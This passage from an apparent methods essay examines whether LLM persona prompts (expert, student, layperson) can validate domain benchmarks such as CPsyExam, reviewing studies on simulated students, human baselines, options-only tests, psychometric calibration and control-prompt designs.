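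Balog and Bakken then tried limiting what the model could remember. In one version, it read the text, wrote down at most four facts and answered from those alone. In another, it saw the question first and could look up two facts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with a second group of real pupils for comparison.

| Who answered | Distance from the pupils' average | Correlation with real difficulty |
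|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| Llama as a fifth-grader | 27.9 points | 0.24 |
| Llama with four remembered facts | 3.7 points | 0.30 |
| Llama with two facts looked up | 23.8 points | 0.46 |

With the four-fact limit, the model's average score nearly matched that of real pupils, but it mostly missed different questions than they did. The two-fact limit led the model to miss more of the same questions as the pupils, but its average score was further from theirs. Under both limits, the model agreed with real pupils far less than two groups of real pupils agreed with each other.

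Guessing probably beats the plain persona on difficulty because the test mixes question formats. A guesser does much better on true-or-false questions than on those that ask for every correct box, and the pupils also found the checkbox questions hardest. The same thing would happen on CPsyExam, which has single-answer and multiple-answer questions, so a fair comparison would calculate the correlation separately for each type. The plain persona also made so few mistakes that it had little chance to show a pattern.

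Balog and Bakken also produced a real version of persona B by taking two models' answers and randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. The correlation with difficulty fell to nearly zero. When they instead told the models to act as below-average students, the instruction had little effect on one of the two.

The memory limit seems to work because it withholds information, since dropping facts at random did about as well as letting the model choose which to keep. But while researchers can take away the text in a reading test, an exam on facts the model learned in training has no text to take away.

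Medical questions more closely match the factual half of a psychology exam. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. They also used 793 questions from Cambridge English tests and about 2,700 from the SAT, the American college admissions test. The Cambridge prompt read "You are a weak student with low-level English proficiency", and the others followed the same pattern. The researchers deliberately kept the descriptions vague to see how the models would interpret them.

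Student prompts typically changed the models' accuracy by less than one point. On the medical exam, 12 of the 21 models scored higher when prompted to act as a weak student than with no role, including GPT-4o, which rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. The largest drop on that exam was 5.5 points, for Llama2-13B, an older model.

Li, Chen and colleagues also treated the 21 models as a class and estimated how hard each question was for that class. Their estimates had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.39 for SAT maths, about 0.3 for the two reading tests and only 0.13 for the medical exam. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were each solved by over 90% of the models. A fact that is obscure to students may be common in a model's training data, so we have little reason to expect a model's weak spots to resemble a student's on this sort of exam.

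### Right total, unknown mistakes

Some models do perform at a student's level when asked to act as one. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a representative sample of American schoolchildren. The basic prompt asked the model to be an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12. More detailed versions told it to make mistakes suited to the grade, or to decide first whether such a student would get the question right.

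They placed each model on the same scale as the students with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. An average student should be at the 50th percentile of ability.

Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th on grade 4 reading, about the level of random guessing. The reasoning model o3-mini stayed above the 86th percentile everywhere. Mistral-7B simulated students much better in reading, dropping from the 84th–94th percentiles to the 56th–69th. No combination of model and prompt worked across both subjects and all three grades.

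Even when simulated students match real ones, the match is only in their total scores. With a fixed set of questions, the Rasch estimate of ability depends on how many questions a test-taker gets right, not which ones, so personas A and B would receive the same percentile. Llama2-13B came fairly close to the average student in maths without being assigned a role, presumably because it was weak at maths.

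### Where simulation predicted difficulty

The best results come from the same national assessment. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ten open models to simulate classes of 300 students answering 631 maths questions. Each prompt gave the student's grade and one of four official skill levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", with a definition of what students at that level can do. It also included the instruction to "completely forget that you are an AI model".

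For each question, the researchers compared the share of simulated students who got it right with the national figure. Averaging three Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Simulated students at the four skill levels also scored in the expected order. When the researchers instead asked models what percentage of students would answer correctly, the correlations were close to zero, so generating individual answers helped.

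The choice of model mattered a great deal, and Llama-3-8b scored only 0.42 to 0.44. Weakness at maths can't fully explain why some models simulate students better than others. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are worse at maths make better simulated students, and Gemma-2-9b, which solved 72% of the questions itself, did beat Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93%. But Qwen3-4b also solved 93%, and it predicted difficulty better than Llama-3-8b, which solved 81%.

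It is also unclear how much the personas contributed. A model that solves 72% of the questions will miss some hard ones without playing a student, and the experiments did not include a class of 300 runs with no student role. Something besides the stated ability may also matter, since giving the students varied first names in classes of 50 raised Gemma-2-9b's correlations by 0.07 to 0.10. A name does not indicate maths ability, so perhaps the names just made the simulated students less alike.

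High correlations don't show that the scores were realistic either, because adding 20 points to every question's success rate would leave the correlation unchanged. The method also generalised less well than the headline figures imply, with a correlation of only 0.31 on 150 questions from a British maths platform.

Another approach uses models of different abilities as the students instead of role-play. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier study that did this for a database course and got a correlation of 0.348. The paper also notes that simulated ability levels don't always match those of the students they are meant to represent.

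### Choosing the same wrong option

Acquaye and colleagues also compared the most popular wrong answer among simulated students with the most popular among real students. The two matched on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. They compare this with a chance rate of 25% for four options. But only three of the options are wrong, so picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. By that standard, the worst model did no better than chance, and the best was only moderately above it. The simulated classes could predict which questions students would miss, but were poor at predicting which wrong answers they would choose.

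Models that play no role can do rather better. For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions in maths, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model chose a wrong letter, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. This fell to 39% to 44% when the researchers scored the text of each option without showing the model the other options.

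The questions differ from those of Acquaye and colleagues, so this doesn't prove that role-play makes errors less human. But models seem to favor the wrong options that students find tempting, even without a persona. Agreement with students' wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a persona makes a model more like a student, unless agreement is higher than it is for the same model without the persona.

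### Feedback about the wrong misconception

A simulated student's wrong answer may come from a stable false belief, or the model may have produced it only to fit the role. One way to tell is to correct the model and see how it responds. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models of 4 to 120 billion parameters this way.

Take the sum 182 − 125. A student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 63 instead of 57. The researchers told the model that it was a student who had given the wrong answer, but not what misconception had caused it. Then the model received one of three kinds of feedback from a teacher:

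- Targeted feedback addressed the actual misconception, here the failure to borrow from the tens column.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of maths.
- Generic feedback said that the answer was wrong and gave no help.

A student who really believes that the smaller digit comes off the larger should usually need the targeted feedback. Misaligned feedback controls for the possibility that any detailed explanation prompts a correction, and generic feedback controls for the effect of merely hearing "wrong". Do and colleagues call a change to the correct answer a flip. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of flips after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, their Selective Flip Score is

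SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A model that flips only after targeted feedback scores 1. One that flips equally often whatever the teacher says scores 0. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

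No model scored above 0.14 on either dataset, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The models that could solve the problems most easily were the least selective about feedback. They seem to have stopped simulating a student and worked out the answer in response to any criticism.

The models may never have learned which misconception they were supposed to have. Do and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the model first explained its wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it as soon as they received the feedback. A bigger limitation is that no real students took the test. Some would surely find their own mistake after hearing only that the answer was wrong, so a faithful simulation should score below 1, though how far below is unknown.

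Training changed the behaviour much more than prompting did. After fine-tuning on examples of selective responses, Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on the other dataset. So a model can learn when a student should hold on to a mistake, but a benchmark builder who only writes a prompt won't get this improvement.

In the multiple-choice version of this test, a layperson who picked Bruner is told that Bruner is wrong and chooses again. They have about a one in three chance of picking Bloom, the correct answer. If a layperson persona picks Bloom nearly every time, its first answer didn't come from ignorance.

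### Why models struggle to "unknow"

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, call the missing quality nescience, meaning the things a person of a given age and education does not know. They think part of the problem comes from using chat models. A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text that people wrote, and is then trained further, which gives it one consistent, helpful voice.

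Their argument treats a base model as a mixture of authors. In symbols, the probability of an utterance u in a context c is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for the speaker's state, including beliefs and goals. The context makes some speakers more likely than others, and the model continues as one of them might. Some of those people were wrong about things, so their false facts and faulty methods are in the mixture as well. Chat training narrows the mixture towards a single assistant.

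This is a reason to expect more human mistakes from base models, but Kang and colleagues don't claim that base models solve the problem. Both kinds of model were trained on Wikipedia and textbooks, and both have trouble answering as if they lacked that knowledge. Base models reproduce many typical human errors but usually make them less often than people do. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, base models matched human conversation more closely, but the experiments did not test exam mistakes.

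Liu and colleagues' exam results suggest the opposite, since chat versions of their models generally matched students' preferences among wrong options better than base versions did. That may be because chat models handle lettered options more easily, in which case the results would not weaken the argument about conversation.

Kang and colleagues also suggest pairing the two kinds of model. A supervising model would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows some fact, and let the base model use the fact that often. If the supervisor estimated that one layperson in twenty had heard of Bloom's levels, about one simulated layperson in twenty would know them. This method depends on the accuracy of the supervisor's estimates, and the weak correlations on the medical exam give little reason to trust a model's estimates of what people find hard.

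### Which psychology student?

All of these comparisons need a specific group of real students, and "psychology student" is too broad to identify one. It covers both an undergraduate who has just started and a doctoral candidate who years ago passed the graduate entrance exam, which is a source of questions in CPsyExam.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the student's level matters. A first-year who knows 15% of CPsyExam's answers and guesses the rest, getting 21% of the guesses right, would score about 33%. A doctoral candidate who knows 70% and guesses equally well would score about 76%. ChatGLM2-6B scored 38.93% when prompted as a student, which could be quite realistic for the first-year but far too low for the doctoral candidate. The doctoral candidate would also score far above the 43.46% the model got when prompted as an expert.

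Experts may not even outscore students on some questions. A student who revised Bloom's levels last week may well do better on them than a clinician who last needed them twenty years ago.

Zhao and colleagues tell the model that the student might understand some basic theories, which suggests a beginner but leaves much unspecified. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits never specify an individual, so two runs with the same description can produce different people without the model making an error. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that researchers write out what the simulated student knows and doesn't know, but it hasn't tested whether models would follow such a description.

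A fuller description of the student can weaken the persona check. If the prompt says that the student hasn't covered educational psychology, the model may miss the Bloom question simply because it is following the prompt. The more precisely the prompt lists the student's gaps, the more the builder has decided in advance which questions the model will miss. Describing the courses the student has taken, without listing the exam's topics, would leave more of the results to the model.

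### What item-level agreement would add

A persona check should look at the gap between groups on each question. Test designers call a question's ability to separate stronger from weaker test-takers its discrimination, and *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* argues for judging simulated students by whether they reproduce it. Suppose 90% of real psychologists and 25% of real laypeople get the Bloom question right, a gap of 65 points, while 95% and 70% get the question about the man washing fruit right, a gap of 25 points. When a model switches from expert to layperson, its score should then fall much further on the Bloom question than on the fruit question.

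If that held across hundreds of questions, several rival explanations of the drop would be hard to defend. A model that was guessing more freely, or choosing wrong answers at random to meet the tester's expectations, would not be expected to lose points where real laypeople do. The agreement would have to hold within each question format, and the persona would have to match laypeople better than the same model does with no role. Each role would also need repeated runs, since a single run gives only one right or wrong answer per question.

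The difficulty is that somebody has to collect the laypeople's answers. Once a builder has answers from real experts and real laypeople to, say, 200 of the questions, the builder can use them to test the exam directly. The personas are then useful mainly for extending the result to the questions that no person answered.

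## Evidence on expertise that needs no persona

Builders of a psychology benchmark can also test it on real psychologists and beginners. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) did this on a small scale in *ConceptPsy*, with another Chinese psychology benchmark of 4,573 multiple-choice questions on 12 subjects. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject. A professional counsellor answered all 600 and got 82% right. Ten non-expert students each took different subjects and averaged 25%, about what guessing would give.

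That gap of 57 points is more than ten times the 5.4 points between CPsyExam's expert and ordinary-person prompts. The two exams differ, since GPT-4 wrote ConceptPsy's questions and each has only one right answer. But even if real people differed only half as much on CPsyExam, the gap would still be about five times the one the personas produced. ChatGLM2-6B, the model in the persona check, scored 65% on ConceptPsy, so it would have to score 40 points lower to imitate those students.

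The choice of 600 questions adds an uncertainty of only about 3 points either way, but the comparison includes just one expert, a counsellor, so it cannot measure how much counsellors vary.

The students' score is also suspiciously low. University students should be able to rule out some wrong options by common sense, yet they got 20% in psychological statistics and 16% in educational psychology. Zhang and colleagues take the low average as a sign that the questions demand specialised knowledge, but the average would also be low if some students had clicked through without reading. Testing real people can therefore raise the same effort problem as persona prompts, although a tester can do more about it, for example by paying for right answers or adding a few questions that any attentive adult would get right.

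If the students did try, the result shows that a general education and some exam technique are not enough to pass. Other differences between counsellors and students, such as practice with this style of question, could still explain the result.

### Larger groups of people

Doctors in training make a closer comparison group, because they share most of the experts' schooling. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult scans to four board-certified radiologists and four radiology trainees. Each person had to write down one diagnosis, with no options to choose from. The radiologists scored 83% overall and the trainees 45%, a gap of 38 points. The scores for each type of scan imply about 87% and 56%, so the gap may be closer to 30 points, which is still large.

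Two radiologists had chosen the scans, and the benchmark was meant to separate novices from experts, so its design accounts for some of the gap. An expert persona can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Every model got a prompt that began "You are a board-certified diagnostic radiologist", and the best of them, GPT-5, scored 30%.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues) has the largest human sample, with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians. Each of its 750 questions describes a patient, adds a new piece of information, and asks how much that should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. Models matched or beat the students on several exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, which summarises the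 published version, the best of ten models scored 67.8%.

These questions have no textbook answer, so the researchers scored responses against the judgements of expert panels. Senior doctors may therefore score well partly because they think as the panel does. If most senior doctors shared a mistaken belief, holding it would raise their scores.

Experts who helped build an exam are also poor judges of how hard it is. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) presents a benchmark of reasoning about physical tasks. The ten experts who supplied its human score had also worked on the tasks and the scoring rules, and the paper warns that the score is not an independent human ceiling.

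Some benchmarks test many experts but no beginners. For *TCMQA* (2026), Huang, Lin and Lin recruited 101 licensed practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine to answer questions from Chinese licensing exams. Three practitioners each answered 4,801 of the questions, and at least two of the three were right on 64.9% of them. An individual who guessed would score about 20% on the five-option questions with a single answer. Without a lay group, nobody knows whether an educated person with no training would score 25% or 55%, and the case that the exam measures expertise depends heavily on that score.

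A low expert score doesn't necessarily count against a benchmark. In *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues asked scientists to predict the results of 405 recent experiments, and a separate group of experts got only about 20% right. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable. They evidently knew something about the field, or at least about which questions could be answered with knowledge of it.

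### Questions calibrated on whole populations

Test designers go beyond comparing two averages and estimate each question's discrimination from the answers of a representative sample of the people the test is for. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, propose doing the same for model benchmarks. They point out that the human score for MMLU came from crowd workers, who represent no particular population.

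For multiple-choice questions they use a fuller version of the Rasch model:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The new terms are c, the chance that someone with very little ability picks the right option, and a, the question's discrimination. The constant 1.7 only sets the scale.

If a question has c = 0.25, b = 0 and a = 1, a person one unit above its difficulty gets it right 88% of the time and a person one unit below gets it right 37% of the time. If a is 0.2 instead, those chances are 69% and 56%, so the question hardly separates the two people. A benchmark builder could drop such a question, or at least look into why it separates people so poorly.

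Fang and colleagues applied the method to eighth-grade mathematics, using released questions and data from TIMSS 2011, an international study of school pupils. This let them place models on the same scale as 56 human populations, and the results differed from those of ordinary benchmark scoring.

Calibration can identify individual questions that don't fit with the rest, but it can miss a fault shared by all the questions, because it estimates ability from those same questions. If every question on a psychology exam really tested how well people read difficult Chinese, good readers would do better on all of them, and every value of a could be high. Detecting this requires an outside measure of ability, such as years of supervised practice. The values also describe how well questions separate people, which may differ from how well they separate models.

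### Taking the question away

The exam whose right answer is always the longest option can pass the persona check. A tester can expose its flaw by deleting the questions and showing a model only the options, because a model that picks the longest one will still score 100%.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran this options-only test on 12 models, with 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

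One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, correctly chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues removed this flaw in the options by replacing the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly picked the glass bottle.

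But a model can also beat chance by using the knowledge that the exam is meant to test. Balepur and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that the models often recalled facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, or inferred the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed some standard checks. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

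So the builder can use a high options-only score to decide where to look, but somebody then has to read the questions. The options in the Bloom question are four educational psychologists, and even an expert in psychology couldn't tell from the names alone which one the missing question was about. If models kept choosing correctly on questions like that, the likely causes would be a pattern in how the options were written or having memorized the exam.

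A score at chance when a model sees only the options is easier to interpret, because it rules out the options alone as the source of the model's marks, though not clues that need the question, such as an option that repeats one of its words. The size of the gap between scores with and without the questions also matters. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the questions as with them when they answered directly, but the gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first. A builder who had tested only direct answers might have blamed the exam for a result that depended partly on whether the models reasoned before answering.

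### Models that were trained differently

Models with different training differ in their knowledge, which a persona does not change. The CPsyExam paper includes one comparison of such models, using a fine-tuned version of ChatGLM2-6B. TCMQA allows a much broader comparison, with 29 models.

Chinese-trained models did far better on it than Western ones. Qwen2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 60.8%, while Gemma 3, with 12 billion, scored 39.6%. Nine models, all from the Qwen family, beat the practitioners' majority vote. Larger models did better within each family, but size predicted scores poorly across families. Huang and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that Qwen's training data contained far more Chinese text.

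That is probably right, but training on Chinese text also improves a model's ability to read Chinese, which would raise its score on any exam in the language. The text may also include the exam itself, since some of TCMQA's questions come from past papers on the web. A comparison between these families therefore can't separate knowledge of Chinese medicine from ability to read Chinese or prior exposure to the questions.

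Qwen2-7B correctly answered 87.3% of the 616 questions that all three practitioners missed, and 86.7% of all questions. Leaked answers could explain part of this, because a memorised answer is equally easy whether or not people find the question hard. They can't explain all of it, since even the weak Western models did about equally well on the questions that people found easy and hard. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level, was between −0.017 and 0.023 for every model compared with the practitioners. Pairs of models agreed more, at 0.06 to 0.23. What makes a question hard for practitioners seems almost unrelated to what makes it hard for models, as critics of human tests for AI systems would expect.

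*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a company with its own radiology model, reports that no general-purpose model passed any of 70 mock sheets for one part of a British radiology exam, or any of 16 for another. MedGemma, which has medical training, also passed none. The developers credit radiology-specific training for their model's advantage. If they are right, the exam requires something more specific than medical knowledge, though practice on similar scans in the same format would also help.

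A cleaner comparison would change only a model's knowledge of the field. A developer could train two copies, one with psychology texts and one without, or take a finished model and apply unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a topic. Either way, the model with less knowledge would score lower without being asked to play a role. No builder of a domain benchmark seems to have published this check. It would be expensive, and psychology is hard to filter out because it appears in novels, news and medical advice. Unlearning may also damage general reasoning, or only train the model to avoid the topic while the knowledge remains, so its ignorance would still be simulated.

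### What experts can judge by reading the questions

Expert review can address an exam's narrow coverage of its field, a weakness that a difference in scores can't reveal. Zhang and colleagues built ConceptPsy from 1,383 concepts in the syllabus for China's graduate entrance exam. GPT-4 wrote four questions on each concept, and three psychology professionals checked them for accuracy, relevance and a single right answer. About 17% of the questions failed this review.

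The list also provides a way to measure an exam's coverage, meaning the share of required concepts it tests. CMMLU, an older Chinese benchmark, has 232 questions on professional psychology, which cover only 59% of the syllabus's 84 chapters. Gaps in coverage matter more when a model's accuracy varies by chapter, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's ranged from 0% on some chapters to 100% on others. Some of that range is chance, because each chapter has so few questions, but two exams that sampled different chapters could still give the same model quite different scores.

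Reviewers can spot a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a missing topic, none of which a persona check would find. But they can't see how a model arrives at its answers. The three professionals could have approved every question in an exam that a model could pass by always choosing the longest option.

Alaa and colleagues compared the content of MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions, with real clinical notes. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its patient descriptions also included only the details needed for the answer, while real notes contain many that don't affect the decision.

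### Exam scores and real patients

Most people who rely on a medical or psychological benchmark want to know how a model would do in practice. To find out whether MedQA predicts this, Alaa and colleagues matched each question to ten real patients whose doctors' notes mentioned the right answer, such as a drug or diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and the patients' notes.

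The last column below is calculated from the other three and does not appear in their paper. If m is the share of MedQA questions a model got right, α its accuracy on the patients matched to those questions, and β its accuracy on the patients matched to the questions it got wrong, then its overall accuracy on real patients is mα + (1 − m)β. The published figures have only two digits, so the results could be off by a few points.

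| Model | MedQA | Real patients | Real patients, after a right MedQA answer | Real patients, after a wrong one (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

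MedQA scores were a poor guide to how the models ranked on real patients. The bottom five models came from a leaderboard for medical models, and four of them beat Llama 3 on MedQA, but none beat it on real patients. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, but leaving it out raises the correlation to only 0.18. A hospital that had used exam scores to choose from this list would have made a poor choice, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

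Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a right answer on MedQA does little to predict success with similar patients, because α, a model's accuracy on patients matched to questions it answered correctly, is not much higher than its overall accuracy. That comparison seems to understate the exam's predictive value, since overall accuracy already includes those patients. Four of the models did 27 to 36 points better on patients matched to right answers than on patients matched to wrong ones. Common illnesses may be easier in both settings, but the exam does seem to give some indication of which conditions those models can handle.

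Part of the drop from exam to practice may come from the loss of MedQA's multiple-choice options. Matching by drug or diagnosis is also crude, because two cases with the same diagnosis can require very different reasoning.

Some researchers test models on patients instead of exams. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, an expert describes a study of 76 patients at one academic centre, in which OpenAI's o1 made the right diagnosis in 67% of triage cases and two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%. A valid exam's scores would have to predict results like these, though the results alone don't validate any exam. The expert also notes that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong.

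### What builders publish, and why personas appeal to them

Few builders collect this kind of evidence. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar topic, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half gave some evidence of validity, but the reviewers counted generously and could accept an argument that the design captured what users want. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

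Comparing scores on similar benchmarks takes little effort and can expose errors. Qwen1.5-14B scored 80% on ConceptPsy with five worked examples, while a Qwen model of the same size, possibly a different version, scored the suspicious 24.99% on CPsyExam with none. Similar models should not score so differently on two psychology exams, so the gap is further evidence of a fault in how CPsyExam's test was run or scored.

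Real experts cost far more. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time building SciPredict, or about $830 and 18 hours for each of its 405 tasks. Most benchmarks need much less, but people rarely answer every question in one. For example, 101 practitioners answered 5,250 of TCMQA's 38,279 questions, and one counsellor answered 600 of ConceptPsy's 4,573.

Personas avoid all of this. A builder can run three roles on every question without recruits or licences, and repeat the whole check after editing the exam. There is no risk of fatigue or looked-up answers. This makes a persona check attractive to a small university group with thousands of questions and no budget for psychologists, and it may help find questions that deserve a closer look.

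However, the options-only test takes just as little work and also covers every question. A human comparison can be fairly small too, because detecting a gap anywhere near 57 points doesn't require answers to the whole exam. With 200 randomly chosen questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions would be about 8 points either way. TCMQA's practitioners typically spent 23.5 seconds on a question, and at that pace ten counsellors and ten laypeople could each answer all 200 in under 30 hours of work in total.

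## How to trace a score drop to domain knowledge

A benchmark builder who can recruit only a few laypeople can still run a much better persona check than the one on CPsyExam. Each control below rules out a different explanation for a lower score. Researchers have used most of these controls separately, but no one seems to have combined them to validate a domain benchmark, so nobody knows how well they would work together.

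### Prompts that differ in one sentence

CPsyExam's prompts differed in the person's knowledge, but also in the effort and the kind of reply they asked for. A better set would change only the sentence describing the person and give the same instructions in every prompt, for example: "Choose the answer this person would give. If they would be unsure, choose the one they would find most likely. Reply with one letter."

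| Role | Sentence describing the person | What the score helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Whether having any role changes the score |
| Irrelevant persona | "This person has a degree, has two brothers and likes the colour green." | How the model does in a role unrelated to psychology |
| Expert | "This person has a degree in psychology and works in that field." | Whether a psychologist's role raises the score |
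| Expert in another field | "This person has a degree in geology and works in that field." | Whether any expert's role raises it |
| Layperson | "This person has a degree but has never studied psychology." | Whether stated ignorance lowers it |

Everyone in the prompts has a degree, so a difference in general education can't explain a gap in scores. The geologist has probably not studied psychology either, so a model that simulates the geologist faithfully should score about the same as when it simulates the layperson. If it scores as well as it does when simulating the psychologist, it is probably responding to professional status or to the words "never studied" rather than to what each person would know.

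The drop is best measured from the score with an irrelevant persona, because that prompt differs from the layperson prompt only in the description of the person. A run with no role also needs slightly different instructions, since there is no person to answer as. A name or a colour in the description can also shift scores, so the builder should average over several irrelevant personas.

A role can make a model worse at following other instructions, which may include the reply format. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had given a model a role, such as cardiologist, and ran each task with and without it. Both versions had the same checkable instructions, such as a word count or a fixed closing phrase, and all eight models followed these 17 to 30 percentage points less often with the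 role. The builder should therefore report how many replies the scoring program couldn't read in each role.

A score can also depend on whether the prompt allows the model to guess. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when asked whether the speaker had known something, but passed when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or hadn't. The model could work out the answer but didn't give it unless it was nearly certain.

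Matching the length of the prompts controls for the effect of adding text. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used this control with Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a financial agent. Repeating the persona's instructions at every step changed the model's behaviour roughly ten times as much as repeating a notice of the same length, so the content clearly mattered. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, got the opposite result with a small French model. Its score rose by 2.33 points with text chosen to help it and by 2.60 points with unrelated text.

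The filler has to be neutral. *PsyAgent* (2026) compared personas with replacements of almost exactly the same length, about 514 tokens each, but acknowledges that material from a mismatched profile may have contradicted the rest of the prompt. Filler details such as having two brothers or a favourite colour seem safer.

### A control test in another subject

Changing even one sentence of a prompt may affect more than the psychology knowledge a model shows, because models fill in what the prompt leaves out. In Lin's example, a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 assumes that the whole market has changed. A model told that someone never studied psychology might similarly assume that they are bad at exams.

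In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found side effects of this kind in all 13 models they tested. For instance, changing only a simulated user's appetite for risk could also change the colour of phone case the model chose.

A control benchmark gives an estimate of the side effect. The builder runs the same prompts on an exam in an unrelated subject, such as geography, and subtracts the drop there from the drop in psychology. These scores are invented:

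| Role | Psychology | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant persona | 80% | 75% |
| Layperson in psychology | 70% | 71% |
| Drop | 10 points | 4 points |

The domain-specific drop is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The prompt seems to lower the model's score by the other 4 points in any subject.

An estimate like this needs many questions because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 11.4 points with 1,000 questions per exam, and it includes zero with 500. Comparing the roles question by question would usually narrow the interval.

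The subtraction also assumes that, apart from the effect of missing knowledge, the prompt lowers the model's score by the same number of points on both exams. That is plausible only if the exams have the same format and are about equally hard for the model. Suppose the layperson prompt makes the model guess on 8% of four-option questions, whatever the subject. The model then loses 8% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing, which is 4.4 points from a score of 80% and 4.0 points from a score of 75%. Those losses are close enough for the subtraction to work. But on a control exam where the model scored 40%, it would lose 1.2 points, and the builder would calculate a domain-specific drop of 8.8 points when the true figure was 5.6.

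A very easy control exam can cause the same error. If the model is certain of every answer, it may still answer correctly even when it's less careful, so the side effect doesn't show in its score.

Education or psychiatry would be a poor control subject. Someone who never studied psychology probably knows less about those subjects too, so the subtraction would remove part of the effect the builder wants to measure.

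Results from Ren and colleagues suggest that adding to the layperson prompt that the person is good at geography would backfire. In their main test scenarios, appetite for risk shifted the choice of colour under 4% of the time when they stated which colour the user preferred, but 38% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, when they stated that the user had no preference. A stated strength in geography might therefore keep the geography score up while the side effect still lowered the psychology score, so the subtraction would remove too little. They studied preferences, so whether knowledge behaves the same way is a guess.

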